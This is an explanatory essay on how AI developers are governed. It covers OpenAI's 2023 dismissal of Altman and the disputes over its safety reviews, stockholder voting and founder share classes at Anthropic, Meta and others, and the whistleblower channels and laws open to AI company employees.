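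Several of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati testified that Altman once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

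These allegations are compatible with WilmerHale's findings, because a director can be satisfied with a company's safety rules and still want to know whether its executives follow them. If Toner's account is right, a director who relied on Altman would have wrongly believed that two features had passed a review. There is strong evidence that the board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour, but little that the directors wanted a stricter release policy than he did. Safety mattered to the dismissal mainly because the board needed accurate information to oversee it.

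### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but practical control depended on whether employees would work for a new one and whether investors would keep funding the work. The directors had almost no control over either.

The directors explained very little about why they dismissed Altman. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and Shear said that the process and communications had been handled "very badly". The behaviour of the best-informed insiders suggests that a better explanation might not have saved the decision. Murati had her own complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever wrote the memo criticising Altman but still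 signed the letter calling for his return. A better explanation would also have been hard to fit in a short statement, because the directors objected to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single serious offence.

The board had no successor the staff accepted. Murati worked to bring Altman back while she held his job, and Gulf News' *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed* listed her among the signatories. Shear arrived from outside in the middle of the crisis, and his first plans included investigating the dismissal. Neither united the company behind the board. A respected insider who supported the dismissal might have done so, but that is a guess, and the directors may not have had such a person.

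Finally, Microsoft gave the staff somewhere else to work. It had publicly hired Altman and Brockman, and Altman later thanked its executives for being ready to welcome everyone. Nobody knows how many employees would have moved. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so the threat to leave worked without anyone carrying it out.

The staff's threat to leave could work as long as the directors believed that enough people would go. Suppose a director scores OpenAI's value to its mission at 100 under a chief executive the board trusts, 60 under Altman, and 10 if most of the staff leave. If the chance of a mass departure is *p*, refusing to rehire Altman has an expected value of 100 − 90*p*, which exceeds 60 only if *p* is below about 44%. A director who was certain that Altman had lied could therefore still vote to rehire him after seeing 700 signatures. This reasoning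 fits Sutskever's testimony that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

According to the staff letter, the board took a very different view and thought that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A director who believed this would judge an OpenAI without staff much more favorably. But the researchers would have kept working, and at Microsoft they would have been outside the nonprofit's control. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, predicted at the time that the dismissal might simply shift fast AI development out of OpenAI.

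A board that dismissed a cautious chief executive to release models faster would face the same problem if the staff were loyal to that person. But investors would probably object less, and employees who owned shares would have a financial reason to stay.

### Insulation or confidence

Some people concluded from the crisis that boards need more insulation from investors and staff. Toner and McCauley went further in a 2024 article that TIME quoted, arguing that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives" and that governments must play an active part. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would prevent a company from abolishing the committee after a dispute, but engineers could still resign.

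Others concluded that a board needs the confidence of the people it governs. A director who has already explained her concerns to senior staff and major investors is less likely to surprise them. OpenAI's new board went some way towards this by adding members with experience of running large organisations, creating an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. Microsoft's observer seat would also have made another surprise less likely, but with the drawback of bringing an investor into board meetings.

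The events of 2023 at OpenAI support the case for winning employees' confidence somewhat better than the case for insulating directors. The outside directors were already unusually insulated, which protected their seats and their judgement but gave them no hold over the employees. Consultation is also risky, however, because Altman's allies could have organised before the vote if the directors had told Microsoft and the senior staff of their plans a week earlier.

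Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told TIME that the "checks and balances" in the company's structure made a similar crisis much harder to cause. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could not itself dismiss anyone at the company.

That limit and the directors' duty to stockholders should make a sudden dismissal less likely, but would help Anthropic's directors much less if they went ahead with one. The company's employees own valuable shares too, and rival laboratories would be eager to hire them. The directors would need a successor those employees trusted, and six of Amodei's co-founders might have strong opinions about the choice.

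### Could it happen again at OpenAI?

Another dismissal looks unlikely. The OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors, but most of the current directors did not take part in the 2023 vote, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thinks the new directors are putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns.

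If the directors dismissed Altman, they would face larger financial interests than their predecessors did. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, about ten times its value during the 2023 crisis. Olson calls Altman's spending "pharaonic", and a company that spends so heavily depends on outside money, which a leadership crisis could interrupt. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, according to Fortune. Until it does, employees who want to sell shares will probably still depend on private sales like the one at risk in 2023.

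The staff would be harder to move to another employer as a group now, because OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, nearly six times as many as in 2023, and few companies could promise jobs to all of them. But a rival could do much of the same damage by hiring only the few hundred who train the most capable models.

The directors can also take the less drastic step of halting a release through the Safety and Security Committee while keeping the chief executive. Employees are less likely to revolt over a delayed product than over the loss of their leader. Halting a release would help with a disagreement about a particular model, but it would not solve the problem the directors described in 2023, because a committee given false information may not know which release to halt. Its members would need to check executives' claims with the people who did the reviews. For example, a director could have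 asked the joint safety committee which of the three GPT-4 enhancements it had approved.

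## Stockholder votes and founder control

In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in five days without voting for directors. Stockholders can vote, but usually only once a year and only on certain questions. If founders hold most of the votes, the other stockholders cannot outvote them on those questions.

### Why a vote on safety is usually advisory

A stockholder who wants outside reviewers to examine every frontier model before release can put a resolution to the annual meeting asking the board to adopt this policy. Under Delaware law the board runs the company, so the directors may ignore the resolution even if it wins 90% of the votes.

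She could also propose a bylaw, which would bind the directors. Delaware lets stockholders amend the bylaws without the board's consent, but the state's Supreme Court limited this power in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008). A union pension fund had proposed a bylaw requiring the software company CA to repay the campaign costs of stockholders who got candidates onto its board. The court held that stockholders could make bylaws on this subject, but that this one was invalid because it might force directors to pay when their fiduciary duty required them to refuse. By the same reasoning, a bylaw could probably require the directors to hear from an outside reviewer before they approve a model, but probably could not require them to get the reviewer's consent. The company's charter could require that consent, but only the board can propose a charter amendment.

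Advisory votes still matter because directors who ignore a popular resolution may face opposition when they next stand for election. A small investor can also nominate rival candidates and ask other stockholders to vote for them. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, but its candidates won three of the twelve board seats because large funds voted for them. The campaign could succeed because no founder or family held a majority of Exxon's votes.

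### The federal rules for proposals

The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how stockholders get a proposal onto the ballot of a listed company. Its Rule 14a-8 requires the company to print a qualifying proposal of up to 500 words in the materials it sends to all voters, which saves the proponent the cost of contacting them. Under thresholds that the SEC adopted in 2020, the proponent must have held one of these amounts of voting stock continuously:

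| Value of stock | Minimum holding period |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | Three years |
| $15,000 | Two years |
| $25,000 | One year |

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 300 shares are worth $25,000. Someone who bought that many when the company listed in November 2026 could qualify in November 2027 at the earliest, while someone who bought only $2,000 of stock would have to wait until late 2029. The rule does not help OpenAI's investors while the company stays private. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI is considering a 2027 listing.

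A company can exclude a stockholder proposal that concerns its ordinary business or would manage the company in too much detail. An instruction to delay a particular model by three months would be easy to exclude on either ground. A request for a report on how the board oversees catastrophic risk is harder to exclude, which is one reason stockholder proposals on AI tend to be requests for reports.

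A company may also exclude a proposal if stockholders voted on much the same subject within the past five years, the most recent vote was within the past three, and support in that vote fell below a threshold. The threshold is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more.

The SEC made it easier for companies to exclude stockholder proposals in 2025. In February its staff resumed considering whether a social issue is significant to the particular company, rather than only whether it matters to society. This probably does little harm to AI safety proposals at AI developers, because the issue is obviously connected to their business. A change in November mattered more. The staff, who had customarily ruled on each company's request to exclude a proposal, announced that they would stop ruling on most requests until the end of September 2026. A company that declared it had a reasonable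 basis for exclusion would receive a letter of no objection, and a proponent who disagreed would have to sue or campaign against the directors.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins had gone further that October and questioned whether Delaware law gives stockholders any right to bring advisory proposals. If courts agreed with him, companies could exclude nearly all such proposals. The SEC also planned to propose rewriting the rule in 2026.

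### What proposals on AI have won

The investment firm Arjuna Capital put similar proposals to Microsoft in December 2023 and to Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta in 2024. Each asked the company to report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. None passed, and the three results were similar, but they differ when the founders' votes are excluded.

| Company | Approximate share of all votes | Founders' share of voting power | Estimated support among other holders |
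|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | No controlling founder | 21% |
| Alphabet | 18% | About 51% | About 37% |
| Meta | 17% | About 61% | About 44% |

The estimates assume that everybody voted and that the founders voted against the proposals. At Meta, for example, the other stockholders hold 39% of the votes, so 17% support overall means about 44% support among them. Founders nearly always vote, but many small investors do not. If only 80% of Meta's other votes were cast, they would make up about 34% of all votes cast, and support among those stockholders would rise to about half.

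These proposals asked for information about a fairly mild danger. Delaying a profitable model would cost stockholders much more, so a proposal to do that would probably win less support. The results therefore suggest that many outside investors want to know more about AI risks, but not that they would pay to reduce them.

Founder control also makes it harder to keep a subject on the ballot. After three votes, a proposal needs 25% of all votes to return. At Microsoft, its supporters have to persuade a quarter of the voters, but at Meta they would have to persuade 64% of the other holders if Mark Zuckerberg opposed the proposal and everyone voted. A proposal could therefore win a clear majority of Meta's outside investors and still be ineligible for the next meeting.

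### How 30% of the votes can elect two directors

In the earlier example, holders of 30% of the votes wanted outside reviewers to examine every model before release. Under ordinary voting they elect no directors, because each share carries one vote for each of the seven seats and the majority's candidate wins every seat by 70% to 30%.

Cumulative voting changes this by letting stockholders put all their votes on a few candidates. Suppose the company has 100 shares, each carrying seven votes, one for each board seat. The dissenters' 30 shares give them 210 votes, and they put 105 on each of two candidates. The majority has 490 votes. To keep out either dissenting candidate, it would have to give six of its own candidates more than 105 votes each, but 490 votes split six ways is fewer than 82 each, so the dissenters win two seats.

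They cannot win a third. Three candidates would get 70 votes each, and the majority could give 98 to each of five candidates.

In general, a group can be sure of electing *n* of *D* directors if it holds just over *n*/(*D* + 1) of the votes. If its share is *x*, each of its *n* candidates gets *xD*/*n* votes. To defeat one of them, the other side must elect *D* − *n* + 1 candidates, who can get at most (1 − *x*)*D*/(*D* − *n* + 1) votes each. The group's candidates get more votes than that whenever *x* exceeds *n*/(*D* + 1). On a board of seven, electing one director takes just over 12.5% of the votes, two just over 25%, three just over 37.5%, and a majority of four just over 50%.

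Delaware permits cumulative voting only if the charter provides for it. Where it applies, the majority generally cannot remove a minority's director without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director. But the majority can weaken cumulative voting by staggering the elections. Suppose two of seven seats come up one year, two the next and three in the third. Dissenters with 30% of the votes win nothing in the first two years, when a seat requires just over a third, and one seat in the third year, when the threshold is 25%. They would have won two seats if all seven had been elected at once.

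Two directors still cannot impose outside review, because they need two more votes if everyone attends. But they can make the board discuss the policy, and a Delaware director has a right to inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to the role. That access could be very useful to dissenters who otherwise know only what the company publishes. A minority that wanted to loosen an existing safeguard would get the same two seats and the same access.

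### Vetoes and supermajorities

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to approve a change, which lets a large enough minority block it. If the example company's charter already requires outside review, stockholders with 30% of the votes can block its removal alone when removal takes 75% of the votes, but not when it takes two thirds, because the other 70% is then enough.

A class veto lets even a very small group of stockholders block a change. If the dissenters hold a separate class of shares, and the charter requires a majority of that class to approve any weakening of the review, holders of just over 15% of the company's total votes can prevent it from being weakened. Delaware law gives every class a limited veto over charter amendments that would adversely change its own special rights, which is one reason holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares sometimes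 get a vote.

Neither rule would have helped the dissenters introduce outside review. They would still have needed the support of the board and a majority of stockholders. If the company had no outside review, the same 75% rule would let a minority who opposed it block its introduction.

Whether a stockholder veto makes a developer more cautious depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If the veto covers charter changes, the existing rules stay in force, whether they are strict or loose. If it covers each release, the model stays unreleased, so a class of stockholders with this veto could delay a release by itself or demand other safeguards in exchange for its consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar power, though it is not a class of stockholders.

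A provision in Anthropic's pre-listing charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, apparently governed changes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers. It gave stockholders two ways to approve a change. The first required separate consent from the holders of the founders' voting stock, of at least half of the Series A preferred shares sold to early investors, and of at least 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The second required 85% of general votes, excluding the trust's own share.

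The second route weakened the vetoes in the first. Early investors holding most of the Series A shares could have blocked a change under the first route. But if those shares carried only 5% of the general votes, the other stockholders could have used the second route to approve the change without them. A minority that relies on a class veto needs to check whether the charter provides a way around it.

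### Anthropic's founder share

The Tech Portal reported that trading in Anthropic's Class A shares began on 19 November 2026. The founders added their Class F share late, and they hold it through a company called Founder LLC. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven draft prospectuses, found no founder share in the first draft.

The share carries 50.1% of general votes regardless of how much stock the founders own, and Anthropic can issue billions of new shares without reducing that percentage. According to *Anthropic-IPO*, each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the offer price, and the 50.1% did not change. A founder who disposes of too much stock can lose membership of the LLC, but Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and remain a member.

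The founders also have votes through the Class A shares they kept. Each still holds about 3.2% of that class, giving each 1.6% of all votes. Together, these shares carry about 11% of all votes. The figure would be about 6% if the company's non-voting shares were counted too. Including their other votes, the seven founders control about 61% of general votes if they all agree, almost exactly Zuckerberg's share at Meta.

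Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The warning applies to stockholder proposals and to elections for the three board seats that the trust does not fill. According to The Straits Times, those seats were to go to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director Anthropic had not yet named.

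Under ordinary voting, the founders can fill all three of those board seats. Under cumulative voting, outside investors, who hold the remaining 39% or so of the votes, could have elected one of the three directors, since one seat would have required just over 25%.

### When the founders disagree

Each founder in the LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can direct all of the share's votes. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, so he has no vote on the share.

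Suppose a stockholder proposes that Anthropic restore its pledge to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. Four founders oppose the proposal, but the other three and all other Class A stockholders support it.

| Voters | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class F share, directed by four founders | | 50.1% |
| Those four founders' own Class A shares | | 6.4% |
| The other three founders' Class A shares | 4.8% | |
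| All other Class A shares | 38.7% | |
| **Total** | **43.5%** | **56.5%** |

The proposal fails even though holders of 87% of the Class A votes support it. If the four founders supported it and everyone else opposed it, it would pass by the same margin, but the board would still be free to ignore it.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so a 55% to 45% split among Class A votes is also the final result. The lawyer writing in The Legal 500 had not expected a company to let the public break a founders' deadlock, and thinks it will be the first thing advisers to large investors ask about.

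This rule gives dissenting founders a second way to win. They need four votes to direct the share, but they can leave the decision to ordinary stockholders by keeping the other side below four. Three dissenters could do this if a fourth founder abstained. If one founder left without being replaced and a majority was still required, three dissenters out of six could do it alone. They would then benefit from knowing what outside investors think. Founders who wanted more caution might prefer losing inside the LLC to a stockholder vote that publicly endorsed faster releases.

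A single dissenting founder needs allies, but has more influence inside the LLC than outside it. If each of the other six founders were equally likely to vote either way, they would split three to three in 20 of the 64 possible combinations, so the seventh would cast the deciding vote 31% of the time. That founder's own shares carry only 1.6% of the general vote.

Founders who resigned in protest would mostly help those they disagreed with. Founders who quit the company can lose their place in the LLC, but the LLC keeps its 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. If the three founders who supported the pledge resigned, the remaining four would keep all of the Class F votes and no longer have to persuade anyone else. The arrangement ends only after the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. The Straits Times' account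 of the prospectus also counts founders' successors towards the minimum, which could extend the arrangement. With three members left, two people could control a majority of the general stockholder vote.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Zuckerberg has more control over Meta's board than Anthropic's founders have over theirs, even though the founders control a similar share of the votes. His 61% lets him elect every director without anyone else's agreement, while Anthropic's founders can fill only three of seven seats. A Meta director who wants to delay a model against Zuckerberg's wishes can vote for the delay but will probably lose their seat at the next election.

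Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes through shares with ten votes each, so they can elect the whole board if they agree. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, so if Brin wanted a stricter safety policy and Page did not, the other stockholders would decide between them.

At both companies, founders give up voting power when they sell their high-vote shares, because these normally become ordinary shares with one vote each. Meta tried to loosen this constraint in October 2026 by planning to give every stockholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share they owned. Half the value of Zuckerberg's stake would then be in non-voting stock, which he could sell over time while keeping all his votes. Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reported that he could have sold a fifth of his new shares immediately, for nearly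 $24 billion according to an estimate in the lawsuits that followed.

Stockholders filed ten of these suits. Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg* lists the California teachers' pension fund and the Danish pension company PFA among the plaintiffs, who claim that the directors gave in to pressure from Zuckerberg. Meta replied that it needs flexible ways to pay for AI, which could require hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. It has agreed not to issue the shares until the end of a trial starting on 19 April 2027. According to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*, this also delays a planned $60 billion stock sale. In 2017 Meta, then called Facebook, dropped a similar plan shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

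The plaintiffs have so far won a delay in court, which they could not have done by voting against Zuckerberg. Founders who want permanent control have good reason to arrange it before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic's founders did. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to add it seven years after listing and ended up in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The Legal 500 predicts that Zuckerberg will fare better than they did because Meta's charter already gives him control.

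xAI's safety decisions belong to a company with a much broader business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that SpaceX now owns xAI, so an investor who objects to xAI's safety framework has to take the complaint to a rocket company. SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026, and The Straits Times contrasts the resulting concentration of power in one person with Anthropic's seven founders.

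SpaceX also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A Texas law passed the next year lets many listed companies accept proposals only from stockholders who have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the votes, for at least six months. Proponents must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. For a small investor, these requirements would be far harder to meet than the SEC's $2,000 minimum.

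### Protection from investors, and from correction

Founders with a secure majority can refuse a profitable release without fearing that investors will vote them out. Suppose Anthropic held back a model for six months and its share price fell by a third. Without founder control, an activist fund could buy 5% of the stock, win over other disappointed investors and take the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Anthropic's founders can outvote these investors by themselves.

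It is less clear how much of this protection the founders needed to add. The trust could already choose four of the seven directors, so investors could not have taken over the board even under the first draft of the prospectus. The Class F share mainly protects against investors who would fill the other three seats, change the charter or approve a sale of the company. These risks are serious for a company with Anthropic's mission, but a narrower veto over charter changes and mergers would have dealt with most of them.

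Legal scholars object that founder share classes raise agency costs, entrench managers and cause economic inefficiency (Petrucci 2025, *The Contractual Limits of Control*). Agency costs arise when the people who make a decision bear little of its cost. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company, so if a bad decision destroyed $100 billion of its value, they would lose $10 billion and other investors would lose $90 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, after which they would lose about $2 billion from the same decision.

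A smaller stake has both advantages and drawbacks for safety. Founders with less stock gain less from a reckless release, but they also lose less from a pointless delay or an accident that ruins the company. They may still want to avoid such delays and accidents for other reasons, including their reputations and the mission, but the share price would be a weaker check on their judgement.

Investors do not seem to have suffered much from founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be partly because founders of very promising companies can demand more votes. Investors' returns also leave out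 most of the harm an AI accident would do to other people.

The stronger objection to founder control is that nobody can easily correct founders who are wrong. Having seven founders, as Anthropic does, helps only if they think independently. If each has a 20% chance of misjudging a dangerous model, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least four of them get it wrong is about 3%. If they always agree, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single founder. The seven left OpenAI together, and some have known one another for more than a decade. They probably share many assumptions, including that a careful company should stay at the frontier.

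Many investors accept founder control for a limited period. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. Under that standard, Anthropic's Class F share would expire by November 2033 unless stockholders voted to renew it. The share currently has no expiry date. Stockholders who think the founders have become reckless or too cautious have to persuade four of them or hope they deadlock.

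## What employees can do from inside

Most employees have no vote on safety decisions, but the company needs their work. An employee who objects to a decision can escalate in roughly this order:

| Step | Who must answer | What protects the employee | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded objection | Usually nobody | Company policy | The manager can file it and carry on |
| Internal reporting channel | Compliance staff or a designated officer | Company policy, sometimes the law | Reviewers may check only who made the decision |
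| Appeal to directors or trustees | Usually nobody | Company policy, sometimes the law | They may be slow or side with executives |
| Collective letter | Nobody | Numbers, sometimes labour law | Executives can praise it and change nothing |
| Refusal to work | The manager who needs the work | The law, if the work is illegal | Someone else can do the work |
| Report to a regulator | The regulator, in some places by a deadline | Whistleblower law | The regulator may have no power over a lawful decision |
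| Public disclosure | Nobody | Very little in the United States | The company can treat it as a leak |

### Putting an objection on record

A written objection shows who knew about a risk before the decision to release, though it cannot stop the release. Directors will find it harder to claim they relied in good faith on staff reports if their board papers included a detailed warning. An employee who later loses their job can also use a dated memo to show that the objection came first.

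Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record every consequential decision before anyone acts on it, including who challenged it and what they said. The challenger should be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. An outside supervisor, but not the public, would know the challenger's name. The public would learn that somebody had objected, what happened next, and the name of any manager who overrode the warning. Without a rule like this, a manager can leave an objection unanswered.

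### Reporting channels at three developers

OpenAI has the most detailed public policy of the three. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers evidence and normally gives an update within 30 days.

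Under the policy, an AI safety concern gets a review that "is not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team and relevant experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the proper people have already considered. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release could therefore learn only that the people in charge knew about the danger and went ahead.

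The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. An employee with evidence that a manager knowingly skipped a required test should probably say explicitly that the violation was intentional, because that allegation calls for an investigation.

Employees can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The compliance team can choose to pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not guarantee employees a hearing before the committee.

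The policy bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and covers contractors as well as employees. It reasonably excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a manager who wants to punish a critic can describe the punishment in those terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

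Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy but not all lawbreaking or other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but under the scaling policy a complaint about that officer's conduct can go to the board. Staff therefore have a way past management, but only if they can point to a broken rule.

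Google DeepMind's staff use the whistleblowing channels of their parent company, Google. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The code bans retaliation and lets employees report concerns to a manager, human resources or an ethics helpline. It applies to all of Google, so it has to cover bribery and expense claims as well as dangerous models.

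Publishing a policy at least lets employees read its terms before they need them. *Call on AI Companies* reports that only one of the six companies AIWI assessed had published its policy when AIWI began campaigning for public policies. The assessment covered openness and did not test whether the channels worked.

AIWI also warns employees to think carefully before reporting internally, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 95 of 100 whistleblowers first complain inside the company, and all 100 face the same risk of retaliation, internal reporters will make up about 95% of the cases.

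### Reaching the directors

Writing to the directors can get a warning past the executives who made the decision. The three OpenAI researchers who wrote to the directors and safety committees later lost their jobs. Even if the company is right that their warnings were not the reason, other employees may not want to take the same risk.

California's SB 53 provides a more formal route through developers' anonymous reporting channels. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, developers must share these reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. On a quarterly schedule, a warning about next week's release could reach the board nearly three months after the release.

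At Anthropic, an employee could also write to the trustees, who do not appear to have any duty to reply. The employee should probably ask them to look into a lasting policy, because the trustees cannot block an individual release.

### Collective letters

A letter with many signatures is harder for a company to dismiss as one person's grievance. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let employees criticize them over AI risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

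The letter won support for better whistleblower protection but, as far as outsiders can tell, did not delay any model. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October, though its Integrity Line was already running before the letter appeared. Legislators in California and Washington later took up the issue. The signatories probably helped put it on the agenda, but OpenAI's agreements with departing staff had already caused a scandal that May.

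*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had over 1,100 signatories at launch, about 85 times as many as "Right to Warn". Two months later, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in a piece with nearly the same title. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Altman agreed and Hassabis said the direction was right.

An executive's agreement doesn't mean that the company will stop a training run, move a release date or rewrite a rule that it would otherwise have left alone. Amodei and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, but that did not require either company to slow down. OpenAI did pause training in August, but it cited the Hugging Face breach and Astra's likely abilities. The signatories may have made a pause easier for executives to defend, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the breach, which happened in the same month as their appeal.

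OpenAI's staff got a decision reversed in 2023, but their letter included a threat to leave together. A company can ignore a petition if the people who signed it will stay whatever it decides.

### Protest and refusal at Google

Google employees won a change of policy in 2018. About 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That year, nine engineers also refused to build a security feature needed for sensitive military work, and Google postponed it.

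Later protesters had much less success. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations and create a body to prevent military use of DeepMind's technology. By August, signatories were complaining that they had received no meaningful response. The employees who protested in 2018 had changed a contract and a policy, but management kept the power to reverse the policy, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

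About 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025. A union could give them paid organisers, legal advice and some protection from being singled out. But if a British union wins recognition through the statutory process, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. A strike over Google's choice of customers might also lack legal protection, which covers disputes mainly about employment.

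American labour law protects many employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but it usually excludes managers and offers much less certain protection to people protesting about what their company sells. Google dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel's government.

An employee who refuses a task is better protected when the task is unlawful. California bars employers from punishing workers who refuse to break the law, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct. Neither would clearly cover an engineer who refuses to prepare a lawful release because it seems reckless.

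### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate.

An employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* reproduces the definition of that term, which requires a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

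LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's explicit protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This probably includes a safety tester but not a salesperson who learns by chance that the tester's results were false. Most employees can still rely on older California law when they report a crime or another legal violation. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the California State Assembly. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an advocate who had wanted broad, standard protections said lawmakers had "winnowed" them down.

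According to FindLaw, a large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell them each month how it is handling their report. If the company retaliates, they can sue and ask for a court order against it, and the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models* lets them recover their lawyers' fees if they win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help someone whose employer gives an unrelated reason for the dismissal.

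### When the risky decision is lawful

Suppose an engineer thinks a planned release could help criminals attack a hospital network, causing about 20 serious injuries and $300 million in damage. The company has followed its own safety framework and broken no law. The engineer wants to warn the authorities before the release.

SB 53 would not protect this warning as a report of catastrophic risk, because the expected harm is below both thresholds. Most other American states protect only people who report legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. An employee in London may also be better protected, because British law covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. But it sets stricter conditions for disclosures to the press than for those to the employer or an approved regulator.

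The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* said it would. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The engineer could therefore argue that inadequate safeguards breach the Act, but a general view that the company should have waited would not be enough.

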